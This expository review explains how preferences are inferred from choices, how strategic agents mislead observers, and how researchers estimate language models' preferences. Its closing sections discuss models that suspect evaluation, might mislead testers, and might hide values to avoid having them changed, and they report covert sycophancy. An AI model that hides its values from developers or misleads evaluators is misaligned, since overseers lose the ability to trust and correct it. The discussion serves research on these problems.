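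With several players, the observer studies one at a time and pays the others to follow private instructions. This lets the observer learn how much each action is worth to that player against every combination of the others' actions. The number of rounds needed is polynomial in the number of combinations, and halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. The lowest possible total payment is roughly proportional to the number of rounds needed, so accurate estimates can be expensive.

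Payments still can't reveal any part of a player's payoff that depends only on what the others do. In the stag hunt, a hunter earns 3 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare. If the hunter's payoff rises by 5 whenever the partner hunts hare, stag is still better by 3 against a stag hunter and hare is still better by 1 against a hare hunter, so the hunter's behaviour doesn't change. But hunting hare together is now worth 6, twice as much as hunting stag together. An observer who had learned everything the payments could reveal could predict how the hunters play but would not know which equilibrium they prefer.

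### Recommending actions

Payments may be too expensive or not allowed. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) studies a moderator, such as a navigation app, that can only recommend actions and see whether people follow them. The moderator announces how likely each combination of recommendations is, then privately gives each player a recommendation. Each player's recommendation is therefore a clue about what the others will do, and the moderator can change the players' beliefs by changing the announced probabilities.

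How much the moderator learns depends on how players respond. Suppose a hunter can also fish, which is worth 0.9 whatever his partner does. If the hunter always takes the best action, he hunts hare when the chance that his partner hunts stag is below 10%, fishes when it is between 10% and 30%, and hunts stag when it is higher. The moderator can find both thresholds but never sees a direct choice between stag and hare, because fishing is better than either whenever those two are close in value. If hunting hare were worth −8.1 when the partner hunts stag and 1.9 when the partner hunts hare, instead of 0 and 1, neither threshold would change. But if the government banned fishing, the hunter would switch from hare to stag at a 25% chance with the original payoffs and at about 15% with the alternative ones.

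Alanqary and colleagues prove that best responses can leave this kind of ambiguity, while what they call quantal responses remove it. Quantal responses reveal each player's payoffs up to a scale and a shift that doesn't depend on the player's own action, as long as no action is weakly dominated (never better than some other action and sometimes worse) and the payoffs avoid certain coincidences. A moderator could recommend hare and see whether the hunter ever switches to stag, even when fishing would be better still. By repeating this with different announced probabilities, the moderator can find the point where stag and hare are equally good. Each halving of the error takes a fixed number of extra announcements.

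Alanqary and colleagues depart from the usual quantal response model, however, by assuming that players never switch to an action worse than the recommended one. The moderator then uses only which actions players sometimes take, not how often. If an ordinary logit player switched to a worse action by mistake, even once, the moderator would wrongly infer that the action was at least as good as the recommended one. The model also assumes that each player judges actions as if the others will follow their recommendations, although the moderator learns most when players don't follow them.

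### What variation cannot fix

These methods all make an assumption about how agents choose and hold it fixed while the situation changes. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies even if the observer knows what a person would do in every possible situation, so observing more situations can't replace such an assumption.

In the tax example, observing more towns would not reveal that taxpayers misjudge how common inspections are. Suppose taxpayers in every town think inspections are a fifth as common as they are. The log-odds of evading still fall in a straight line as inspections increase, but the slope is now λ(1 + F)/5. The same line implies an F of 8.5 if taxpayers are well informed and about 47 if they hold this mistaken belief, and any additional towns would also fall on it. To separate the two explanations, the observer would have to change or measure what taxpayers believe, for instance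 by publishing the inspection rates and then assuming that taxpayers believe the announcement.

Payments can't rule out an agent that always takes the worst option, like the reversed taxpayer. Such an agent would avoid whatever the observer paid it to do if it liked money, but it would respond to payments normally if it disliked money. Payments also don't help identify taxpayers who misjudge inspections, since they may respond sensibly to money. If the government paid people to comply, an F of 8.5 with correct beliefs and an F of 47 with mistaken ones would predict the same response.

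## Agents who know that their choices are being studied

Most of the methods so far assume that agents choose without thinking about how the observer will use the information. But people who expect others to use their choices against them have a reason to choose differently.

Suppose a buyer values a good at 10, and the seller thinks the value is either 10 or 4. The price today is 7. If the buyer pays it, the seller learns that the value is 10 and charges 10 next period. If the buyer refuses, the seller concludes that the value is 4 and charges 4. Buying today therefore earns the buyer 3 today and nothing next period, while refusing earns 6 next period. The buyer refuses whenever next period's payoff counts for more than half as much as today's.

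An observer who takes the refusal at face value will think the good is worth 4 to this buyer. But a patient buyer refuses whether the value is 10 or 4, so an observer who understands the strategy learns nothing about the value from the refusal, and watching more patient buyers wouldn't help. Refusing can get the buyer a lower price even if the seller understands the strategy. If the seller thinks there is a 30% chance that the value is 10, charging 10 earns 3 on average and charging 4 earns 4, so the seller still charges 4.

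The seller can find out the value by lowering today's price until a buyer with a value of 10 does at least as well by buying as by refusing. If the buyer gives next period a weight of 0.8, refusing is worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, so this buyer will buy today only if the price is at most 5.2. As the weight approaches 1, this maximum price falls towards 4, where both kinds of buyer accept and the seller again learns nothing.

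### The ratchet effect

Economists first studied this problem in centrally planned economies, where a factory that did well was likely to be given a higher target the following year. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes this practice as an almost universal feature of economic planning. Managers who anticipate the higher target produce less than they could, which is known as the ratchet effect.

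Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, study a planner who can't commit to how rewards will change. In a 1983 version, they consider two periods and a firm whose productivity is either high or low. A productive firm earns more if the planner thinks it is unproductive. To get the firm to reveal its productivity, the planner may have to pay a larger bonus per unit than would be best in a single period, just as the seller had to cut the price to 5.2. They expected some form of the ratchet effect in any long relationship where one side knows more than the other, including taxation.

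The seller's inability to commit matters a great deal. If the seller could promise to charge 7 both times, a buyer with a value of 10 would buy today, but the seller would have to ignore what the purchase revealed. The seller can do better with a more flexible promise. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) finds that in most games of a broad class, a leader gains from adapting to new information if they can fully commit to a plan for using it.

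Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (*Competition and the Ratchet Effect*) observed substantial ratchet effects among workers on performance pay in a laboratory labour market. Competition in that market nearly eliminated these effects.

### Selling to a patient buyer

Websites sell advertising space one view at a time, and often only one advertiser wants a given view. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) examines whether a website can learn what price to charge an advertiser who comes back thousands of times.

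Suppose each view is worth 1 to the advertiser, but the advertiser refuses every price above 0.05. A standard low-regret algorithm will soon learn to charge about 0.05. Its regret is low in the usual sense, because any higher fixed price would have earned nothing if the advertiser had behaved the same way. Amin and colleagues therefore compare the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer.

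The seller's loss provably depends on the buyer's patience. Let H be the sum of the weights that the buyer gives to the sales, 1 + γ + γ² and so on. If γ is 0.9 and there are many sales, H is about 10. When the buyer's values lie between 0 and 1, every pricing algorithm loses at least H/12 to some buyer. If the buyer doesn't discount at all, H equals the number of sales, so the loss stays a substantial share of revenue however long the seller spends learning.

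Against an impatient buyer with a fixed value, the seller can successfully use a simple rule of starting at the highest price and lowering it slightly after each refusal. For a buyer who values each view at 0.5, the formula in Amin and colleagues caps the loss over a million sales at about 4% of the honest revenue if γ is 0.9, and at about 40% if γ is 0.99. Even 0.99 is very impatient for someone who buys thousands of views a day, since a sale 500 views later has less than 1% of the weight of the current one. Advertisements do lose value over time, for instance after the advertised film has opened, but hardly that fast.

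The seller can still learn a patient buyer's values by charging random prices that don't depend on past choices. The buyer then has no reason to refuse a good price. But the seller can't then exploit this knowledge, because a buyer who expected that would have behaved differently from the start.

### Imitating someone with other payoffs

Agents can mislead an observer while behaving consistently. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) studies a follower who always best-responds according to false payoffs. The leader tries out strategies, infers the follower's payoffs from the responses, and settles on the strategy that seems best.

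One of their examples could describe an employer who chooses the share of days that require overtime. Each day of overtime is worth 1 to her if the worker stays, and everything else is worth 0. The worker gets 0 on days with overtime and 1 on days without it, and could earn 0.2 a day elsewhere. An honest worker will stay if overtime is required on at most 80% of days, so the employer chooses 80%. But if he behaves as if he could earn 0.9 a day elsewhere, he threatens to leave whenever overtime exceeds 10%. The employer then chooses 10%, and the worker gets an average of 0.9 a day instead of 0.2.

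Birmpas and colleagues prove that a follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least what she could guarantee herself whatever the follower did. They also show how to calculate the best false payoffs quickly. In the example, the employer can guarantee herself nothing, so the worker can get almost everything. His behaviour fits the false payoffs perfectly, so testing his choices for consistency would not expose him.

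The deception requires the follower to know the leader's payoffs and to keep pretending. A leader who expects deception can also plan for it. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) looks for the leader's best policy when each type of follower will imitate whichever type gets the best treatment.

### Responding more slowly

An observer can make deception less attractive by waiting before acting on what an agent does. In the opening example, suppose a refusal today lowers the price from 10 to 4, but only for one purchase seven periods from now. If the buyer multiplies payoffs by 0.9 for each period of delay, the gain of 6 is worth about 2.9 today, which is less than the 3 that the buyer would give up by refusing. If the refusal would also bring a gain of 6 in every period after that purchase, the seller would have to wait 29 periods before lowering the price to make refusing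 unprofitable.

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, turn this into a general method. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the observer waits D rounds before using a choice, the agent will never give up more than

γᴰ / (1 − γ)

in any round to mislead the observer. With γ = 0.9 and a delay of 50 rounds, this is about 0.05. With γ = 0.99, the observer must wait about 760 rounds for the same guarantee. Processing choices in batches has a similar effect.

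The agent's choices are then nearly best responses. When two actions are almost equally good, the agent can pick the slightly worse one to mislead the observer, so the learning algorithm has to tolerate small errors. This is similar to the tax example, in which a taxpayer could lose up to 0.1 per return and F lay between 2.5 and 5. Haghtalab and colleagues design error-tolerant algorithms for problems that include pricing and protecting targets from attack. For two of the problems, they also have versions that don't require the value of γ.

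The delay has to be long if the agent is patient, and no delay is long enough if the agent doesn't discount the future at all. The observer also has to commit to waiting, which may be difficult for a seller who has new evidence that a buyer would pay more.

### Lying to one's own software

Many advertisers tell a bidding program what a click is worth to them and let it bid for them. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that advertisers can gain by lying to their own program about that value, even though it bids in their interest, because other advertisers' programs react to its bids.

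In a rescaled version of one of their examples, two firms choose how much to produce, the price is 60 minus their total output, and each unit costs 30 to make. Each firm tells its program its cost, and the programs learn to play the equilibrium for the reported costs.

| Reported costs | Outputs | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report 30 | 10 and 10 | 40 | 100 and 100 |
| First firm reports 22.5, second reports 30 | 15 and 7.5 | 37.5 | 112.5 and 56.25 |
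| Both report 24 | 12 and 12 | 36 | 72 and 72 |

When the first firm reports a low cost, its program produces more, and the rival's program responds by producing less. But the second firm has the same incentive to lie. If each firm reports the cost that is best for it given the other's report, the outcome is the one in the last row, where both are worse off than if they had been honest.

An observer who assumed equilibrium would infer from the outputs in the last row that each unit costs 24 and that the firms earn 12 on each unit, but they really earn 6. The programs are in equilibrium, so the method recovers the costs the firms typed in, but these aren't their true costs.

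The same thing happens in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, even though honest bidding is always best for people who bid for themselves. A companion paper, *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), gives an example in which a user who values the good at 0.4 faces a rival who values it at 0.5. If both tell their programs their true values, the first user always loses. By claiming a value of 1, this user can win almost every auction at an average price of about 0.27. The rival's program loses whatever it bids, so it never learns to bid as high as 0.5. In first-price auctions, Kolumbus and Nisan find that users do best to tell their programs the truth if the programs use a common type of learning algorithm and their bids stabilize. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) adds randomness to the auction rules so that programs learn to bid the values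 they are given, which removes the reason to lie.

### Agents who want to be understood

Someone showing a robot what to do wants it to draw the right conclusion. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this as a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. They prove that the person's best strategy may differ from how they would act alone.

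In their example, the person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to the person and a paperclip 0.49. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expected this would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 in total. The person gives up 0.02 in the demonstration and gains 4.1 afterwards.

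In simulated navigation tasks, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot made better decisions after demonstrations meant to teach than after efficient ones. An efficient demonstrator goes straight to the best place and stays there, while a teacher also visits other good places. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solved larger versions of the game and found that the robot does better still if it interprets the person's behaviour as teaching.

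But the robot may not know whether the person is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that must work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, an ordinary walker uses the grass and the pavement equally often, while a teacher always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot initially thinks it equally likely that the grass is allowed or forbidden, and then sees someone use the pavement. It becomes two-thirds sure that the grass is forbidden if it assumes the person is an ordinary walker, and certain if it assumes the person is teaching.

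A robot that mistakes teaching for ordinary behaviour is less confident than it should be, while the opposite mistake can leave it certain and wrong. Milli and Dragan prove that, when the person and the robot share the same payoff, the first mistake never leads to a worse result than the second. The proof assumes that teaching works at least as well as ordinary behaviour on a robot that treats all behaviour as ordinary. That assumption may fail if the person has a different kind of learner in mind.

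They also used data from 60 people who moved around grids where each colour of tile was either safe or dangerous. Some of them knew that a learner would see their path. The robot that assumed ordinary behaviour was slightly more accurate even for people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason may be that the model of teaching fit only 70% of these people better than the model of ordinary behaviour.

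The people trying to teach often walked in loops over safe tiles. Interpreting these loops was easier for the literal robot because it started with the information that no tile except the goal was worth more than zero. An observer without that information might have concluded that people like walking in loops.

### When choices can be taken at face value

An agent has no reason to mislead anyone if its choices can't affect how others treat it later. This is true of a buyer who appears only once, even if the seller uses the purchase to set prices for other people. It is nearly true of a taxpayer when the authority sets one inspection rate for the whole country. Targets that depend on colleagues' results also weaken the link between doing well and facing a harder target. According to a five-year study of a large travel company, described in IESE (2015), such targets work better than ones based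 only on a person's own past results.

Agents may choose strategically even when the researcher has no power over them. An economist who studies old auction records can't affect the bidders, but the bidders may have been trying to influence the auctioneer. Amin and colleagues cite evidence from Benjamin Edelman and Michael Ostrovsky that advertisers bid strategically in search auctions and that this reduced the seller's revenue. Methods that pay players or recommend actions to them are also vulnerable to strategic behavior if players expect their responses to affect later offers.

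Ordinary people may also choose strategically when they know their choices are being studied. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports strong evidence from an online experiment that people change their behaviour when they believe it will improve their recommendations. Even older participants, whom one might expect to be naive about algorithms, did so. In a survey afterwards, some participants said they do this on the platforms they use themselves, some to help the algorithm and some to hide information from it. An observer would therefore have to work out whether a person was trying to inform the algorithm or hide something from it, and would face the same problem with an AI model that suspects it is being tested.

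Pretending has drawbacks for the agent, however, which limit how far choices depart from preferences. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) models a regulator who offers people incentives to choose a sustainable option and learns from their choices. Someone who imitates a more reluctant person may get better offers, but has to turn down some that they would like to accept. In *Learning From Social Interactions* (2026), a seller infers people's tastes from how often they interact with one another, and buyers change those interactions to get lower prices. Learning raises the seller's expected revenue by 12.5% if buyers don't know about it. If they do, their manipulation lowers revenue by at most 3.9%, so the seller still gains from learning. The manipulation also harms buyers who place a low value on the product, because the seller guards against it by leaving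 some of their demand unmet.

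## Inferring the preferences of AI models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are in some ways ideal subjects for these methods. A researcher can ask a model the same question thousands of times, in separate sessions so that earlier answers don't affect later ones, and can examine the internal computations of some models. People are also letting these models make more decisions for them, so it matters what a model tends to choose when its instructions leave the choice open.

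### From pairwise choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, set out the procedure that many later studies follow. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. They then fitted a random utility model with normal noise instead of the extreme value noise behind logit choice:

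probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μ_y) / √(σₓ² + σ_y²)).

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of its noise, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model picks x 84% of the time.

To check the fit, Mazeika and colleagues predicted choices that they had left out of the estimation. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also made fewer circular choices, and in the largest the chance of a cycle among three outcomes was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues cite earlier studies, in which models divided budgets between goods, as evidence that models can act rationally in small tasks.

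Their most controversial result concerned the value of human lives. They asked models to compare saving different numbers of people from different countries, and concluded that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Critics objected that the question did not specify that the other group would die, so a model might treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the more welcome one. In a rerun of the experiment, the original wording gave a rate of about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life, while wording that specified who would die gave a rate of about 1.7.

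Mazeika and colleagues' method of calculating these rates can also exaggerate small differences. For each country they fit a curve, utility = a × ln(number of lives) + b. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is exp((difference in b) / a). If b differs by 0.46, the rate is 1.6 when a is 1 but 10 when a is 0.2. A high rate may therefore reflect the model's low sensitivity to the number of lives rather than a strong preference for one nationality.

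### Reading a utility index inside the model

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. It gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and picks one with probability proportional to exp(score / temperature), where temperature is a setting that controls randomness. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is exactly logit choice. When a model answers with a single token, the logit formula is true by construction, whereas economists can only assume it for people. Researchers can also read the scores directly in open models, whose internals anyone can inspect.

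They tested seven open models and five closed ones, none of them among the strongest now available. Each question offered investment portfolios with a stated expected return μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of risk), both in per cent. They assumed that a portfolio's utility is

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where a higher β means more risk aversion, and that the log-odds between two portfolios are a precision κ times the difference in V.

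Every model was risk-averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. Suppose one portfolio returns 8% with a standard deviation of 20%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. The estimates imply that Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B would pick the riskier portfolio 59% of the time, while Mistral's Ministral 3 8B would pick it 35% of the time. Precision varied much more than risk aversion. An extra unit of V multiplies the odds of choosing a portfolio by 4.4 for Google's Gemma 4, but only by 1.04 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

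Buchanan and Foster also ran six tests of whether the choices are consistent enough to describe with a utility function. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Test | What a consistent model does | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers with one of the letters on offer | 0.76 to 1 |
| Reflexivity | Picks each letter equally often when the portfolios are identical | 0 to 0.84 |
| Monotonicity | Favours a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1 for every model |
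| Transitivity | Avoids circular choices | 0.86 to 1 |
| Continuity | Becomes indifferent at some point as a portfolio gradually improves | 1 for every model |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third one appears | 0.12 to 0.92 |

The last result is consistent with logit choice, which guarantees that the odds between two options don't depend on a third only while the scores stay the same. Adding an option changes the text that the model reads, and this can change every score.

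Reading the scores removes sampling error, as unlimited answers to the same question would, but it doesn't show whether a model picked "A" because of the portfolio or because of the letter. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem therefore applies to the scores as to any other complete record of behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear formulas to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity while it read a description of that outcome. In the largest models, these formulas predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted to the choices themselves. This shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it to choose.

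To check their method, Buchanan and Foster trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one to have a β of 0.0001 and the other 0.0045. From the models' answers to new questions, they estimated 0.000087 and 0.00456. They report that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their own standard errors both fall outside, although the gaps are too small to matter much in practice. Because the training taught the models the same formula that the estimator assumes, the check shows that the method works when the formula is right, but not that the formula describes models without this training.

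### Option order and wording

Many models favour whichever option comes first or has a particular letter. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when they have to choose. When offered a car or $3,000, GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders. But it consistently chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Averaging over the two orders, which turns "always A" into an even split, also made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices.

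A model that almost always answers "A" may still prefer one of the options. Suppose it prefers x to y by 1 unit of log-odds, and being listed first adds 5. It then picks x 99.8% of the time when x comes first and 1.8% of the time when x comes second. The average is 50.8%, which looks like indifference. Averaging the log-odds instead, as Buchanan and Foster do, gives (6 − 4)/2 = 1, the true difference. Without the position bias, the model would choose x 73% of the time. Averaging log-odds works best when a researcher can read the model's scores, because ten answers will usually include none of the rare choices.

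In the open models tested, position never decided the choice when one portfolio was clearly better. It decided 14% of choices that required weighing return against risk, and 42% of choices between portfolios of about equal estimated utility. So the bias does little harm when the options differ greatly in utility, but it affects the close choices that are most useful for estimating preferences.

The wording of the prompt can affect the estimate more than the choice of model does. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same portfolios in a compact table instead of sentences, their estimate of Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, a bigger change than the gap between any two models under the original wording. The model's behaviour changed much less. The probability of choosing the riskier of the two portfolios above rises only from 46% to 52%. Llama hardly responds to either return or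 risk, so its β is a ratio of two small numbers, and a small change in either can change β a lot. Gemma 4 responds far more strongly, and its β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 under all three wordings they tried.

When Buchanan and Foster let four small models reason before answering, the position bias became larger in all four and also switched direction in one. Estimates from single-token answers may therefore be a poor guide to AI agents that reason at length before acting.

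### Separating a model's beliefs from its preferences

A portfolio question states the risks, but in most decisions a model has to judge them. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed Manski's advice and asked models for the probability that a patient had an illness, given information about the patient. Separately, they asked the models to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. If a model is indifferent between diagnosing and ruling out at probability p, it treats a missed illness as (1 − p)/p times as bad as a false alarm, which is the formula for F in the tax example. If p is 20%, the model treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm.

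They fitted these costs by logit for GPT-5 (with high and minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They also asked each model what costs it was using. The table shows how many decisions each set of costs explains when combined with the model's reported probabilities.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
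| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |

The comparison favours the fitted costs, because the researchers estimated them from the same decisions that the costs are used to explain. In some settings the models also deferred nearly every time, a pattern that a very low cost of deferring fits easily. Still, a gap as large as the one for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning suggests asking a model about its priorities can be a poor way to learn them.

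Yamin and colleagues then told the models the true probabilities. If a model's beliefs and preferences are separate, replacing its beliefs while keeping its costs fixed should predict how much its decisions improve. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 only when they re-estimated the costs from the new decisions, because the models now acted as if deferring were more costly. This is a problem for any method that changes beliefs to isolate preferences, because it assumes that preferences stay the same. For example, an observer who publishes inspection rates to learn F assumes that the announcement doesn't change F.

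### Models playing games

When a model plays against someone else, the observer also has to allow for what it expects the other player to do. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a share of a sum and a responder accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Each model played 100 times at each stake. The study estimates a payoff function that economists often fit to people:

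payoff = own money − α × (amount by which the other is ahead) − ρ × (amount by which the player is ahead).

The lowest offer that a responder accepts reveals α. If a responder is indifferent between accepting and rejecting 30% of the sum, then 0.3 − 0.4α = 0, so α is 0.75, which is within the typical human range of 0.6 to 1.0.

The study infers ρ, which represents guilt about having more, from the average offer, but this inference is harder to justify. The typical human ρ is 0.2 to 0.3. When a proposer with a ρ of 0.3 gives away a dollar, the gap narrows by two dollars, which relieves 60 cents' worth of guilt, less than the dollar given up. According to the formula, such a proposer would offer nothing if the responder couldn't refuse. An offer of 40% may therefore reflect what the model expects the responder to accept rather than guilt.

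The estimates also depend on how random the model's choices are. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Bayesian inference to estimate preferences and precision together in three games. It gives the models personas meant to induce particular preferences, which makes it easier to judge whether the estimates are sensible. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) uses the level-k model instead. For a single-token answer, the precision depends partly on the temperature setting. Halving the temperature doubles the precision and leaves the payoffs unchanged.

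### Do the fitted utilities motivate models?

A utility function that predicts a model's held-out answers may still be of little use for predicting what the model does in other situations. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the usual procedure with seven models. The outcomes were government policies and lives saved among people of different religions, people of different nationalities and animals of different species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome.

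They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposal abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The instructions said that if the model's work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared 8,400 pairs of results without knowing which version each came from.

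| What differed between the two versions | Version expected to be better won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| With or without an appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| No stated outcome or a harmful one | 59.5% |

The first figure has a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, so any effect is small. The other rows rule out some easy explanations. The models could do better work, the judges could recognise it, and the results for harmful outcomes show that the models don't simply ignore what their success would lead to.

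The models may have doubted that the sponsor existed, or they may have preferred some good causes to others but worked equally hard for all of them. But they performed no better when offered highly ranked outcomes than when offered nothing, so trying their best for every cause doesn't fully explain the result. The 94% figure comes from testing the utilities only on more questions of the same kind. As with the students in three-bidder auctions, a good fit under the original conditions didn't guarantee good predictions under new ones.

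Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made the choices more consequential by having 20 models do the tasks they chose. The models were more likely to choose a shorter version of a tedious task, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than of a creative one, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking, which Wang and colleagues call covert sycophancy. Other things equal, a model was about six times as likely to choose a question without an unwelcome answer.

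The models' strongest preference was for what the researchers call leisure. The researchers let models write about anything they liked, worked backwards to questions that would produce similar texts, and found that models almost always preferred these to real questions from Quora. Style may partly explain this, because a language model helped write the leisure questions and the researchers also found that models prefer well-written questions. It is also unclear what a model gives up by choosing a longer task. A person gives up time, but we can count the extra work as a loss to a model only if we assume that the model would rather not do it.

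### Models that suspect a test

Recent tests have found that leading models often suspect researchers are evaluating them. A model that suspects this has little reason to believe in a sponsor or a rescue, so its choices may reflect what it thinks the researchers want to see. It could also have a motive to mislead them. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which their own values had changed. If this preference guides behaviour, a model might hide any values that its developers would want to remove. Zhou and Ackerman's results give some reason to doubt that such rankings guide behaviour, but their experiment didn't test models' preference for keeping their own values.

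Repeating the questions doesn't help, because a model can give the same misleading answer every time. Consistency tests don't help either, because a model that consistently played a part would pass them, as would the worker who pretended to have a better job offer.

### What would count as a preference

Wang and colleagues define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, which lets them avoid the question of whether models feel anything. The five positions still imply different interpretations of the same choices. For example, GPT-4o preferred $10,000 to a car and a car to $1,000, but when choosing between the car and $3,000, it always picked whichever option was labeled "A".

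An observer who assumes that the model always takes its best action must conclude that it either values the car and $3,000 equally or values the letter A. One who assumes that the model's mistakes follow a logit model adds a term for the letter and treats the log-odds averaged over both orders as the preference. A more cautious observer would conclude only that the car is worth between $1,000 and $10,000 to the model, and would want to see the same range under other wordings.

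An observer who estimates mistakes and preferences together could measure the bias by offering a choice between two identical cars, then correct for it in the other choices. This assumes that the bias is the same size in every choice, but Buchanan and Foster found that in several models it varied with the portfolios on offer.

A sceptic could say that the choices fit just as well with a model that wants to say "A" and makes a mistake whenever the sums are far enough from $3,000. Most people would reject this explanation because they assume that a letter isn't worth wanting. This assumption is probably right, but it is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and asking GPT-4o about more cars would not confirm it.
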